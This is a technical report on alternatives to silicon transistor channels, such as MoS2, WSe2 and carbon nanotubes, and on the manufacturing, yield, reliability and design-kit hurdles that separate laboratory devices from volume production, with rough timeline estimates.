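The partners reported that 94% of the transistors were operational, meaning that the maximum current was more than 100,000 times the minimum. A transistor that passes this test can turn on and off, but it may still carry too little current for fast logic. *ASML, TSMC and Imec scale 2D transistors to 50nm pitch* (van Gerven, 2026) calls the 94% a yield, but it is the share of working transistors, not of working chips. If 6% of transistors fail at random, a circuit of 11 transistors has about an even chance of working, and a circuit of 100 would work about once in 500 attempts.

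Matching silicon's pitch is an advance, but the transistors don't yet have the shorter gate that is the main benefit of a 2D channel. Their 28-nm channels are more than twice as long as the 12-nm silicon gate in the earlier example. Their gate insulator was equivalent to about 2 nm of silicon dioxide, whereas the roadmap's limit is 0.9 nm for everything between the gate and the moving charge.

imec said that the work brings "industry-ready" 2D transistors closer. Tom's Hardware concludes that it leaves manufacturing problems rather than doubts about whether anyone can build the devices at this pitch. Those problems include transferring the sheets cleanly at factory speed, lowering the contact resistance and proving that the transistors last. Tom's Hardware expects the first products to use 2D transistors for modest jobs among the wiring or on the back of the wafer, with silicon still doing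 the main logic.

### Processors made from 2D materials

Building a processor is a separate challenge from making individual transistors, because every transistor has to work with its neighbours. *A microprocessor based on a two-dimensional semiconductor* (Wachter, Polyushkin and colleagues, 2017) describes the first such processor, built at the Vienna University of Technology with 115 MoS2 transistors. It worked on one bit at a time and ran programs from an external memory. Nearly 80% of the separate modules worked, but only a few percent of the complete processors did.

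The largest so far is RV32-WUJI, which Fudan University and Shaoxin Laboratory in China reported in April 2025. It has about 5,900 MoS2 transistors on a sapphire base and runs RISC-V, an open set of instructions that commercial chips also use. In one test, it added two numbers and then added a third to the result.

In June 2025, Penn State followed with a smaller processor that uses both types of transistor, about 1,000 n-type made from MoS2 and 1,000 p-type made from WSe2. It has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and skips the next step if the result is negative. With enough memory, a programmer can in principle do any calculation by repeating an instruction like this, though it takes many steps. Penn State's *World's first 2D non-silicon computer developed* calls it "a computer capable of simple operations".

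| Processor | Year | Transistors | Clock speed | Transistor types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vienna, MoS2 | 2017 | 115 | 2–20 kHz (estimated maximum) | n-type only |
| Fudan, MoS2 | 2025 | About 5,900 | 1 kHz | n-type only |
| Penn State, MoS2 and WSe2 | 2025 | About 2,000 | Up to 25 kHz | Both |
| Apple M3 Ultra, silicon | 2025 | 184 billion | About 4 GHz | Both |

Apple's chip has about 30 million times as many transistors as Fudan's, and its clock is about 4 million times faster. The gap in computing speed is even larger, because Fudan's processor handles only one bit per clock cycle. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes it at least 32 cycles, so it can do about 30 additions a second.

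Much of the slowness comes from how the circuits are designed and made rather than from the material. Fudan's channels are 3 µm long, about 100 times as long as those in the imec demonstration. Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *A complementary two-dimensional material-based one instruction set computer*, attribute the speed limit of the Penn State machine to unwanted capacitance in the circuit. A simple ring of five MoS2 inverters has oscillated at 2.65 GHz, so each inverter switched in about 38 trillionths of a second. But it needed a 3.1-volt supply, and charging the same capacitance at that voltage takes about 20 times as much energy as at 0.7 volts.

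The processors also use far more energy than silicon. Each switching operation in the Penn State machine takes about 100 picojoules, while Nvidia's H100 completes an entire 16-bit arithmetic operation with less than 1 picojoule. Using both transistor types greatly reduces idle power. According to Trakarnvanich and colleagues, one of the Penn State circuits draws as little as 16 trillionths of a watt when idle, compared with about 1.4 millionths of a watt per gate in the Vienna processor.

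Reducing faults may be harder than increasing speed. Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025) reports that 99.92% of Fudan's transistors worked, but only 7% of its 64-bit registers did. Each register is a small memory circuit with 1,152 transistors, so about 40% should have worked if independent transistor faults were the only cause of failure. The remaining failures must come from something else, such as the wiring, or from transistors that work alone but vary too much to work together. The Fudan team blames its relatively low-grade laboratory cleanroom and unsteady tools.

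Another group tried to improve its yield by optimizing all the steps of the process together. Over about 130 batches, it adjusted the crystal growth, the transfer, the circuit layout and the later steps, using an algorithm to help choose the changes. It produced a working 120-transistor processor. Even after these changes, nearly all the individual transistors worked but only 61.5% of the group's one-bit storage circuits did.

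Memory chips have come somewhat further. Researchers have made a 1-kilobit memory from 6,144 MoS2 transistors in two stacked layers, with a yield of 98% in the first layer and 97% in the second. Another group built a flash memory chip that ran at 5 MHz, with MoS2 storage cells on top of ordinary silicon circuits. That chip could lead to a product sooner than an all-2D processor, but it does not count as a replacement here because its logic still uses silicon transistors.

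CNews reports that a Chinese company, Shanghai Atomic Technology, opened a demonstration line for Fudan's MoS2 WUJI processors in January 2026. This is a step towards a product, but it is well short of volume production.

### Carbon nanotubes

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, rolled into a cylinder about 1 nm across. A transistor can use one or more of these tubes as its channel, and they are thin enough for the gate to control the current well. They also conduct unusually well. In a block of silicon, vibrating atoms can deflect an electron in any direction, but in a nanotube they can only turn it back, and most vibrations are too weak to do that.

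*The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (Bharadwaj, Thovelil and colleagues, 2025), a review of nanotube transistors, reports that an electron in a clean tube typically travels more than 1 µm before scattering, far more than the length of a modern channel. It also reports that electrons enter a nanotube channel from the source at about 400 kilometres per second, roughly four times as fast as in silicon and over ten times as fast as in MoS2.

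A single tube with good contacts carries only 15 to 20 µA, so a competitive transistor needs many tubes side by side. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest 50 to 200 per micrometre. At 15 to 20 µA each, these would carry a total of 750 to 4,000 µA per micrometre. The low end of that range is close to the roadmap's target of 780.

The hardest problem is that a tube can be a semiconductor or a metal, depending on how the sheet rolls up. Chemists describe the roll with two whole numbers, n and m. If their difference is divisible by three, the tube behaves as a metal and the gate can't turn it off. When growth is uncontrolled, about one tube in three is metallic.

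Chemical sorting removes most metallic tubes, but even a tiny fraction left behind would affect many transistors on a large chip. A chip with 100 billion transistors, each 20 nm wide and holding four tubes, would have 400 billion tubes. If one in a million were metallic, about 400,000 transistors would leak current permanently.

The tubes must also have the right diameter. The band gap is inversely proportional to the diameter, and a tube 1 nm across has a gap of about 0.75 eV. Bharadwaj and colleagues consider 0.9 to 1.3 nm suitable for logic. Thinner tubes are harder to connect to metal, and wider ones leak more current. One common growth method produces many tubes only 0.75 nm across, so manufacturers would have to accept worse contacts or sort the tubes by diameter as well.

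In 2019, a group at MIT built RV16X-NANO, a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 carbon nanotube transistors, both n-type and p-type. It ran standard RISC-V instructions and printed a message beginning "Hello, world". The designers avoided the combinations of logic gates in which a metallic tube does the most harm. They estimated that this lowered the required share of semiconducting tubes from 99.999999% to 99.99%. The following year, the group transferred its nanotube process to two commercial chip factories, which used 200-mm wafers and much older processes than those for advanced logic.

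The best-known result since then is a small AI chip that Peking University reported in 2024. It has about 3,000 nanotube transistors and multiplies 2-bit numbers in a grid, much as commercial AI chips do with longer numbers. The group used it to recognise handwritten digits with up to 88% accuracy. This shows that nanotubes can do a useful calculation, but the chip has fewer transistors than RV16X-NANO had five years earlier.

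Recent work on single transistors has been more encouraging. Shen and colleagues describe a contact made of gold over a thin layer of selenium. It was originally for p-type WSe2 but also works on nanotubes. Contacts account for a larger share of the resistance as the channel shrinks, so improving them matters. Although electrons can tunnel through very short nanotube channels, a transistor with a 5-nm gate needed only 73 mV for each tenfold change in current, which is respectable at that length but no better than good silicon.

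Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that three practical barriers remain: purifying the nanotubes, making reliable contacts, and a slow drift of the threshold voltage during use. Nanotubes have been used to build a larger processor than 2D semiconductors have, and electrons move faster in them. The more recent demonstration on a 300-mm wafer used 2D semiconductors, with TSMC and ASML taking part. For a general-purpose processor, that demonstration probably matters more than the nanotubes' advantages, because it addresses the tools and dimensions that a modern fab would use.

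### Germanium, III–V compounds and bismuth oxyselenide

The first transistor, built in 1947, was made of germanium. Positive charge carriers move through germanium about four times as easily as through silicon, which makes it attractive for p-type transistors. But germanium leaks more because its band gap is smaller, and good n-type contacts are difficult to make. Its carrier mobility also falls sharply when the crystal is only a few nanometres thick. Laboratories have made small germanium CMOS circuits, but the material does not solve the problem that limits silicon.

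III–V compounds combine elements from two columns of the periodic table, such as indium and arsenic or gallium and arsenic. Electrons move quickly through them. Bharadwaj and colleagues give indium arsenide nanowires the same entry speed as carbon nanotubes, about four times that of silicon. III–V compounds are already sold for other uses, such as the gallium arsenide chips that amplify radio signals in phones.

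The Cray-3, a supercomputer delivered in 1993, used gallium arsenide logic. Its manufacturer went bankrupt two years later. A few other supercomputers of that period also used gallium arsenide, but silicon CMOS soon offered far more transistors for the same price.

For modern logic, III–V compounds have three main drawbacks. The spacing of their atoms doesn't match silicon's, so engineers need extra layers between the two crystals to limit defects. Their p-type transistors are much weaker than their n-type ones. Their electrons are fast because of their low mass, but that also lets them tunnel more easily through a short channel.

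Bismuth oxyselenide (Bi2O2Se) is a newer layered crystal. Unusually, its surface oxidises into an insulator that suits a transistor gate, much as silicon's surface oxidises into silicon dioxide. Shen and colleagues describe a transistor in which this insulator surrounds a 30-nm channel on all sides. It carried more than 1,000 µA per micrometre at only 0.5 volts and switched in about 2 trillionths of a second, not counting delays from wiring.

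That combination of current and low voltage is one of the best results for any new channel. But the crystal's electrons are light, so tunnelling may become a problem sooner than in MoS2. The crystal is also n-type, so a CMOS version would need a p-type partner such as WSe2. Its largest circuits are still far smaller than the MoS2 processors.

### Tunnel transistors and other steep switches

A tunnel transistor gets below the 60-mV limit by filtering out the hottest electrons. A band gap in its source removes the energies these electrons would otherwise have. The gate moves the energy levels in the channel until they line up with the occupied levels in the source, and electrons then tunnel across. When the levels no longer line up, the current stops abruptly.

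Many groups have measured less than 60 mV this way. In 2016, a team at Lund University in Sweden reported a III–V tunnel transistor that needed 48 mV for each tenfold change in current. At 0.3 volts, it carried about 10 µA per micrometre. Charging a wire to 0.3 volts takes less than a fifth of the energy needed at 0.7 volts, but the transistor's current was almost 80 times smaller than the roadmap's target, so a circuit built from it would be very slow.

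In a tunnel transistor, a barrier thick enough to block stray tunnelling when the device is off also restricts the current when it is on. Defects also give electrons intermediate energy levels inside the band gap, so the device switches off less sharply. Tunnel transistors may suit sensors and other slow devices that run on very little power, but they don't yet look like a replacement in fast processors.

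Another steep switch uses impact ionization. A strong electric field accelerates a charge carrier until it knocks others loose, and these free more, so a small change in gate voltage sets off an avalanche. *A steep switching WSe2 impact ionization field-effect transistor* describes a device that needed only about 10 mV for each tenfold change in current. The device worked in an inverter with an ordinary MoS2 transistor.

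But the device needs a higher supply voltage than today's silicon, which cancels the main reason for wanting a steep switch. A carrier must gain at least the energy of the band gap to free another, and in WSe2 that takes more than one volt across the channel. The channel was also 2 µm long.

A negative-capacitance transistor keeps the ordinary channel but adds a ferroelectric to the gate insulator. A ferroelectric is a material with an internal electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse. During part of the reversal, the voltage across the ferroelectric falls as its charge rises, the opposite of a normal capacitor. If the rest of the gate can hold the ferroelectric in that state, the barrier in the channel moves by more than the gate voltage does, and the current can change tenfold with a gate-voltage change of less than 60 mV.

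Experiments have shown such steep switching, but researchers disagree about whether it comes from stable negative capacitance or from the polarisation flipping during the measurement. A ferroelectric tends to settle in one of two states and stay there, so the current depends on the gate's past voltage as well as its present one. This is a problem for logic, although it is useful for memory.

A Peking University device from 2026 illustrates the more natural use, storing data. Xinhua's *Chinese researchers create advanced transistor with ultralow power consumption* (2026) reports that it has a gate only 1 nm long and works at 0.6 volts, whereas flash memory needs 5 volts or more. For logic, the most practical result may be a better insulator, which would extend the use of silicon transistors rather than replace them. In 2022, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, put a related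 film on silicon transistors. It acted like a layer of silicon dioxide about 0.65 nm thick and did not reduce mobility.

### Spin, superconductors and reversible logic

Spintronic devices store a bit in the magnetic orientation of electrons. A magnet keeps its orientation without power, so a spintronic circuit could hold its state while switched off. Intel researchers estimated in 2018 that one design, which switches a magnet with an electric field, could use 10 to 30 times less energy than CMOS.

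That figure is a projection. Magnets usually take around a nanosecond to switch, far longer than a good transistor. They also produce a weak electrical signal, and a logic gate's signal must be strong enough to switch the gates after it. Adding CMOS amplifiers solves this but uses some of the energy saved. Companies already sell magnetic memory, where slower switching matters less, but there is no comparable product for logic.

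Superconducting logic is faster than silicon, and small circuits have run at hundreds of gigahertz. Its basic switch, the Josephson junction, is two superconductors separated by a thin barrier, and circuits can represent bits with tiny pulses of magnetic flux. In 2020, a group at Yokohama National University reported a 4-bit processor with more than 20,000 junctions, each of which used about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per operation. This is below Landauer's limit at room temperature, which is possible because the processor runs at 4.2 kelvin, where the limit is about 70 times lower.

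Cooling offsets much of the energy saving. An ideal refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at that temperature, and real ones may need several hundred to a thousand. At 1,000 joules of work per joule of heat, the Yokohama junction uses about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation. That is slightly above the range Ho and colleagues give for a transistor in an ideal future CMOS chip, but well below what today's chips use once wires are included.

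The size of the circuits is a bigger obstacle for AI. Published processes fit a few million junctions into a square centimetre, and dense superconducting memory barely exists. An AI chip needs billions of switches and fast access to a lot of data. Superconducting logic might make sense in a large, permanently cooled computing centre, but it can't simply replace the transistors on existing chips.

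Reversible logic doesn't need a new device, and an MIT group made a prototype reversible processor with ordinary silicon transistors in the late 1990s. Because the circuits charge slowly, a designer must add more transistors to maintain the number of operations per second. The circuits also need a power supply that can take energy back efficiently at high frequency.

### Where each candidate stands

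No candidate supplies all new advanced chips or half of installed AI compute, so the table leaves out those two finishing lines. It includes the silicon CFET for comparison, since that design is also advancing. IBM announced a chip with stacked silicon transistors in June 2026, and *工程师在一枚微芯片上集成千亿晶体管* (李, 2026) put its density at nearly 100 billion transistors per square centimetre. IBM calls it a 0.7-nm chip, although its smallest features are 14 to 20 nm wide.

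| Candidate | First device | First working processor | First product in advanced logic | Main thing it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silicon CFET (not a replacement) | Yes | Test chips | No | A process for volume production |
| 2D semiconductors | Yes | Yes, about 5,900 transistors | No | Reliable large circuits and good contacts |
| Carbon nanotubes | Yes | Yes, over 14,000 transistors | No | Pure, dense and evenly spaced tubes |
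| Germanium | Yes | Small modern CMOS circuits only | No | Good behaviour in very thin channels |
| III–V compounds | Yes | Yes | Briefly, in 1990s supercomputers | Good p-type transistors and a match with silicon |
| Bismuth oxyselenide | Yes | No | No | A p-type partner and larger circuits |
| Tunnel transistors | Yes | No | No | Enough current |
| Impact-ionization transistors | Yes | No, one inverter | No | A low supply voltage |
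| Negative capacitance | Yes | No | No | Steep switching without memory effects |
| Spin logic | Yes | No | No | Speed and a strong output signal |
| Superconducting logic | Yes | Yes, over 20,000 junctions | No | Density, memory and operation without deep cooling |
| Reversible logic | Uses silicon | Prototype | No | Speed and an efficient way to recover energy |

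## What separates a laboratory transistor from a factory process?

A laboratory needs to make only one good transistor, but a factory has to put about a hundred billion on each chip, nearly all alike. Researchers have at least partly solved most of the individual problems with 2D semiconductors and carbon nanotubes, though often in separate devices. Combining the solutions and removing rare faults takes many test runs, and a complete run takes months. The process must then pass ageing tests, and chip designers need software models of it before they can use it.

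### Growing the crystal and moving it

A 2D crystal usually starts growing at many random points on a wafer. The islands spread until they meet, and the atoms don't line up at the boundaries. *Process integration and future outlook of 2D transistors* (O'Brien, Naylor and colleagues, 2023), a commentary from Intel, reports crystal grains more than 10 µm across, but few defect-free crystals that cover a whole wafer.

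If grain boundaries formed a square grid with 10-micrometre spacing, about 0.3% of channels measuring 12 by 20 nm would lie across one, or 300 million on a chip with 100 billion transistors. These transistors might still switch, but they would behave differently from their neighbours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that worrying about grains could be a distraction, because the contacts usually limit the current once gates are shorter than 10 nm.

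Crystal growth has improved since then. Shen and colleagues describe covering sapphire with a single layer of lanthanum atoms, so that the islands all grow in the same orientation and merge into one crystal. The method has worked on 6-inch wafers, which have a quarter of the area of a 300-mm wafer. Even a single crystal has small defects, such as missing atoms. One of the better MoS2 films had 2.9 × 10¹² defects per square centimetre, or about seven per 12-by-20-nm channel.

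Growing the crystal directly on the chip's own wafer normally takes about 1,000 °C, and that wafer may not be a good template for the crystal. The crystal can instead be grown on sapphire and transferred at about 300 °C. According to *Continue the Scaling of Electronic Devices with Transition Metal Dichalcogenide Semiconductors*, most transfer methods only handle wafers of 6 to 8 inches (150 to 200 mm). In 2024, imec demonstrated a transfer method for 300-mm wafers. The method bonds the film to the new wafer from the centre outwards, which prevents bubbles, and then uses light to release the temporary carrier. More than 99.5% of the film transferred intact, but it had been grown on oxidised silicon rather than sapphire.

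The last 0.5% matters more if it is scattered across the wafer than if it is all in one place. It amounts to about 3.5 square centimetres of a 300-mm wafer. A single damaged patch of that size near the edge would ruin a chip or two, but the same area split into specks 0.1 mm across would make 35,000 specks, with hundreds in every large chip.

### Contacts and doping

A transistor loses voltage at the two metal contacts where current enters and leaves the channel. At the roadmap's target current of 780 µA per micrometre of width, each contact loses 0.078 volts for every 100 ohm-micrometres (Ω·µm) of resistance. If the two together may lose at most a fifth of a 0.7-volt supply, each needs a resistance below about 90 Ω·µm.

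| Contact | Resistance (Ω·µm) | Voltage lost in two contacts at the target current |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n-type MoS2, heat-resistant metals | Over 1,000 | Over 1.6 V |
| n-type MoS2, sealed bismuth | Under 200 | Under 0.31 V |
| p-type WSe2, chloroform treatment | About 2,500 | 3.9 V |
| p-type WSe2, oxygen before metal | 1,869 | 2.9 V |
| p-type WSe2, oxygen after metal | 104 | 0.16 V |

Bismuth and antimony make the best contacts to MoS2, but they don't tolerate heat well. Bismuth melts at 271 °C, and a thin antimony film disappears within a minute at 400 °C. In *Bismuth Confinement* (2026), Wu, Hung and colleagues, including TSMC researchers, sealed the bismuth under aluminium oxide to stop it flowing away or evaporating. They found that their transistors still worked well after ten minutes at 400 °C. However, the channels were at least 100 nm long, and the resistance in the table excludes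 the long bismuth lines leading to the contacts.

p-type contacts have typically been about ten times worse, but Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Low contact resistance and high current density in ballistic p-type transistors*, report a large improvement. They heated WSe2 in a little oxygen, which filled the gaps left by missing selenium atoms. Doing this after depositing the metal gave a contact resistance 18 times lower than doing it before. One transistor with a 16-nm channel carried 1,532 µA per micrometre at 1 volt. *High-current p-type transistors from precursor-engineered synthetic monolayer WSe2* (2025) describes an earlier gain from better-grown crystals, with a contact resistance of about 404 Ω·µm.

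In the best laboratory devices, p-type transistors can now carry as much current as n-type ones. But Sun and colleagues tested their contacts with a gate insulator of 15 nm of silicon dioxide, which is far too thick for a modern chip. Advanced chips also need contacts only 10 to 20 nm long, and O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody knew whether bismuth and antimony would meet the resistance target at that size.

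A transistor also needs extra charge in the short stretches between the gate and the contacts, or those stretches add resistance. In silicon, phosphorus or boron atoms supply this charge. Sun and colleagues' oxygen treatment added 8.2 × 10¹² charges per square centimetre, so a strip 5 nm long and 20 nm wide would contain about eight added charges. A difference of one or two would noticeably change the transistor.

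Manufacturers could regrow the crystal in those stretches with other atoms in it, or place charges next to the sheet, but those charges can scatter the electrons. *Comprehensive Review on Doping Strategies for Two-Dimensional Tungsten Diselenide* lists dopants that withstand air and heat, and doping with nanometre precision, among what researchers still need. Processor designers also want several threshold voltages on one chip, so they can use fast, leaky transistors only where speed matters. O'Brien and colleagues found little research on how to provide these voltages in 2D materials.

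### Insulating and stacking the sheets

To compete with silicon nanosheets, 2D transistors will probably need several stacked sheets, with the gate around each one. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that six 2D sheets fit in the height of four silicon ones, so each needs to carry only two-thirds as much current as a silicon sheet. imec reported working stacked MoS2 transistors in 2024.

The insulator around each sheet must be physically less than 3 nm thick to fit, and electrically equivalent to about 1 nm of silicon dioxide. Shen and colleagues set a stricter target of under 0.5 nm for future nodes. *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (2025) cites an MoS2 transistor that reached 1 nm in 2022, but the 300-mm demonstration by imec, ASML and TSMC in 2026 only reached about 2 nm.

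Fabs normally make such thin insulators by atomic layer deposition. A gas reacts with free bonds on the surface until it has used them all, then a second gas prepares the surface for the next layer. The surface of a 2D crystal has few free bonds, so the insulator tends to start in scattered patches and leave holes between them.

Manufacturers must also etch away temporary layers above and below each sheet without damaging it, and many silicon etching recipes don't work for this. At some stages the sheets are supported on only two or three sides, and the surface tension of a drying liquid could collapse them. Even etching the holes for ordinary contacts is difficult. Wu and colleagues have not yet found an etch that cuts through the insulator above the MoS2 and stops reliably at the crystal.

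### Heat and contamination

Every part of the transistor must survive the steps that come after it. Building the wiring requires temperatures of 350 to 400 °C, often in hydrogen. A chip has more than a dozen wiring layers, so its transistors probably spend much longer at that heat than the ten minutes in Wu and colleagues' test. imec would like to form the channels of stacked 2D transistors below 600 °C. If the 2D transistors are built on top of finished silicon ones, the limit is 400 °C. These limits make it attractive to transfer 2D material grown elsewhere, despite the extra steps.

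A new material can also damage other products in the same factory. Gold, for example, moves quickly through hot silicon and increases leakage, and a trace from one wafer can spread to others through a shared furnace or chemical bath. Trakarnvanich and colleagues list the contact metals of eleven 2D logic circuits, and all eleven include gold. Some nanotube transistors are made n-type with potassium, an alkali metal that can drift through a gate insulator and shift the threshold voltage.

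Fabs already restrict copper to certain machines for similar reasons. A chipmaker could do the same for a new channel material, but it would have to buy extra equipment or give up capacity. imec and its partners used tungsten contacts instead of gold, and Tom's Hardware reports that their demonstration ran on standard production tools. That is encouraging, although contamination would do less damage on a research line than in a fab full of customers' wafers.

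### Nanotube purity and spacing

Carbon nanotubes don't have grain boundaries, but manufacturers have to sort them and lay them down evenly. One sorting method puts the tubes in water with two polymers that separate into layers. Semiconducting tubes move into one layer and metallic tubes into the other, which routinely gives purity above 99.99%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues calculate that a small logic circuit with 200 tubes has about a 2% chance of containing a metallic tube at 99.99% purity, and a 0.02% chance even at 99.9999%. Because a chip has so many circuits, designers will probably have to keep using layouts that tolerate metallic tubes, as RV16X-NANO's designers did.

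The best arrays have just over 120 aligned tubes per micrometre, which is dense enough for a competitive transistor. At that density, a transistor 20 nm wide gets 2.4 tubes on average. If the tubes landed at random, about 9% of transistors would get none (e^(−2.4) ≈ 0.09). Real arrays are more evenly spaced, but a transistor with two tubes still carries a third less current than one with three. Matching silicon's uniformity would take much more precise spacing or many more tubes per transistor.

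Nanotubes also lack free surface bonds, so insulators form beads on them instead of a smooth film. Exposing the nanotubes to nitrogen dioxide first gives the insulator something to attach to. Researchers have used this method to make insulators equivalent to less than 1 nm of silicon dioxide.

### One failure in a trillion

If each transistor has an independent probability p of being faulty, a chip that needs all N of its transistors works with probability (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np) when p is small. At imec's fault rate of 6%, a circuit of 100 transistors has about a one in 500 chance of working, as mentioned earlier. For a chip of 100 billion transistors to have a 90% yield, p can be only about one in a trillion, which is nearly 11 orders of magnitude below imec's rate.

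Spare circuits make the target easier to reach. The full design of Nvidia's H100 has 144 processing blocks, but the main version uses only 132, so a chip with up to 12 faulty blocks is still usable. Suppose a chip of 100 billion transistors has the same number of blocks and spares, and every fault lands in a different block. A 90% yield then allows an average of about 8.6 faults per chip, or one bad transistor in 12 billion, compared with 0.1 faults per chip without spares. This removes about two of the 11 orders of magnitude.

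Real faults often come from dust, scratches or badly printed patterns, so engineers usually count fatal defects per unit of area. With D defects per square centimetre and a chip of area A, the yield is about e^(−AD). At 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, 44% of chips the size of the H100 would be perfect. For 90% to be perfect, a 300-mm wafer could have only about nine fatal defects.

Laboratory tests are too small to detect faults this rare. If 1,000 transistors all work, an engineer can be only 95% confident that the fault rate is below 0.3%. Confirming a fault rate of one in a trillion with the same confidence takes about 3 trillion transistors without a failure, or 30 complete chips. Fabs therefore test new processes on large memory arrays, where each cell has an address, so engineers can find exactly where a fault is.

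### How a process improves

Engineers improve a process through learning cycles, in which they change something, run wafers, measure the result and decide what to change next. For many questions they use a short run with only the relevant steps, such as depositing an insulator and measuring its leakage. A short run may take days or a couple of weeks. A full run makes complete chips with all their wiring. If each layer takes a day and a chip has up to a hundred layers, a full run can take more than three months. Priority wafers that skip the queues might finish in half the time.

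Chipmakers rarely publish how many cycles a node needed, but a rough estimate is possible. If a node takes four years to develop, engineers have time for about 15 full runs one after another, or 30 at the priority pace, and fewer once measurement and decisions are included. They also have time for about 100 two-week short runs on each part of the process. They start new wafers long before the previous ones finish and can treat each of the 25 wafers in a batch differently, so they run far more experiments in total. But they can act on results from complete chips only about 15 to 30 times.

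An ordinary new node reuses most of the previous node's steps, but a new channel material would start with much higher fault rates in several steps. If each full cycle halved the fault rate, going from 6% to one in a trillion would take 36 cycles, or nine years at three months each. If each cycle cut it by a factor of ten, 11 cycles would be enough, which is less than three years. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because progress is never so regular and short runs can do much of the early work. The number of full cycles depends heavily on how much engineers learn from each one, so better-chosen experiments, perhaps with AI's help, would reduce it.

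Interactions between steps make that learning harder. A process with 500 steps, each with one adjustable setting, has about 125,000 pairs of settings, far too many to test. Such interactions already appear in the 2D experiments. The aluminium oxide that protected Wu and colleagues' bismuth contacts also held a fixed positive charge, which drew electrons into the channel. Protecting the contacts therefore lowered the threshold voltage, which circuit designers depend on.

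Some defects appear only when a factory makes many chips. Material builds up on the walls of a machine and flakes off after thousands of wafers. Two machines of the same model can give slightly different results. A fault that affects one transistor in ten billion will probably not appear in a test of a million.

imec hopes to gain this experience by starting with easier jobs. It would first use 2D transistors as power switches that turn blocks of silicon logic on and off, around the A7 node, and then in memory layers around A3. These transistors can be larger and flat, and the power switches need only one type. The approach would teach manufacturers how to handle 2D films in volume years before the main logic depends on them, although it wouldn't test the tiny contacts and stacked sheets that the main logic needs.

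### Ten years of ageing in six weeks

A chip that works when it leaves the factory can still fail early. Charges get stuck in the gate insulator and shift the threshold voltage, the insulator can break down, and metal atoms move along the wires. Customers want chips to last about ten years, so engineers test them by running them hotter and at a higher voltage than normal, which speeds up the ageing.

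Many ageing processes follow the Arrhenius law, in which the speed-up from heat is:

speed-up = e^[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, the temperatures are in kelvin, and Eₐ is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the rate of ageing depends on temperature. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a common assumption for silicon chips, a chip ages about ten times faster at 125 °C than at 85 °C. If the higher voltage speeds up ageing by another factor of nine, a 1,000-hour test, or six weeks, represents ten years of use.

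The result depends strongly on the activation energy. If the true value were 0.5 eV, the same test would represent only about five years. Engineers find the value by measuring how the time to failure changes with temperature, and they have decades of such data for silicon. A transistor with sealed bismuth, oxygen in its crystal and a gap under its insulator may fail in ways that silicon doesn't, each with its own activation energy. A process that is slow at 125 °C but hardly depends on heat could be the main cause of failure in normal use, and a hot test would miss it. Some tests therefore have to run longer under milder conditions.

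Sample size also limits what a test can establish. A common standard requires testing 77 chips from each of three batches, with no failures allowed. Passing gives 90% confidence that fewer than 1% would fail, but a data centre with 100,000 chips could still lose hundreds. Engineers therefore stress many individual transistors until they break, then extrapolate to the rarest early failures, which also requires a model of how the device fails.

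Reliability testing of the new materials is at an early stage. imec and the Vienna University of Technology have studied how crystal thickness, grain size and orientation affect the reliability of 2D transistors made on 300-mm wafers, and imec says they have found the root causes of the problems. O'Brien and colleagues warn that stacked 2D transistors may not pass reliability tests. Hoang, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Low resistance p-type contacts to monolayer WSe2 through chlorinated solvent doping*, found that the benefits of their chloroform treatment lasted more than eight months, which is good for a laboratory device but far short of ten years. If a process fails reliability tests, fixing it requires another full run and another round of stress tests, so a single failure can add four or five months.

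### Design kits and cell libraries

Chips with billions of transistors have to be designed with software, so chipmakers give their customers a design kit, a package of files that describes what the process can make and how it behaves. The kit includes the minimum sizes and spacings, the properties of the wires, and a compact model, a set of equations that gives each transistor's current at any combination of voltages. The equations have to be simple enough for a computer to simulate large circuits quickly.

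Trakarnvanich and colleagues describe the lack of mature compact models for 2D transistors as a "valley of death" between device research and chip design. Most existing models treat electrons as drifting through the channel and colliding, which leaves out quantum effects that matter below 10 nm. Full quantum simulations include those effects but are too slow for simulating circuits. Some groups use them to simulate a single transistor and fit simpler equations to the results. Others train machine-learning models on measured currents.

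Designers also need a cell library, a collection of ready-made logic gates and storage circuits with known speed and power use. If a library has 1,000 cells and each needs simulating at 50 combinations of voltage, temperature and manufacturing variation, that makes 50,000 sets of simulations, and changing the transistor means repeating them. Computers can run these fairly quickly. It takes longer to make the manufacturing process stable enough that the measurements behind the transistor model stay valid.

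Some cells may not work in an immature technology. In Fudan's MoS2 processor, which had only n-type transistors, four-input NAND gates and several other complex gates were too sensitive to electrical noise to be used reliably. Full CMOS should remove much of that problem, but it needs well-matched transistors of both types.

A large chip takes years to design, so customers have to start before the process is finished. They work from early design kits that rely partly on predicted performance, and the chipmaker updates the kits as new measurements come in. If contact resistance turns out higher than predicted, a nearly finished design may miss its target speed and need changes. The previous node gives silicon customers a good idea of what to expect, but the first customers for a new channel material wouldn't have an earlier node to compare it with.

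## How long would the change take at the industry's usual pace?

At the industry's usual pace, advanced processors with 2D channels in their main logic would probably enter volume production in the early or mid-2040s. imec's roadmap puts the first such node at about 2041, and extrapolating from the current spacing of TSMC's nodes gives 2043 or 2044. Past changes to the transistor and its manufacture took between 4 and 34 years to get from demonstration to production, though the figure depends heavily on which demonstration is counted as the start. None of those changes replaced the silicon in the channel.

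### Four changes that succeeded

The table gives two starting points for each change, an early demonstration that the principle worked and a later one that was much closer to what factories eventually made.

| Change | Early demonstration | Later demonstration | First volume production | Gap from early / later demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-k metal gate | 1999, hafnium-based insulators on silicon | 2003, Intel's complete transistors | 2007, Intel | 8 / 4 years |
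| FinFET | 1989, Hitachi's upright channel | 2002, Intel's three-sided gate | 2011, Intel | 22 / 9 years |
| Gate-all-around | 1988, Toshiba's pillar with a gate around it | 2017, stacked nanosheets from IBM and partners | 2022, Samsung | 34 / 5 years |
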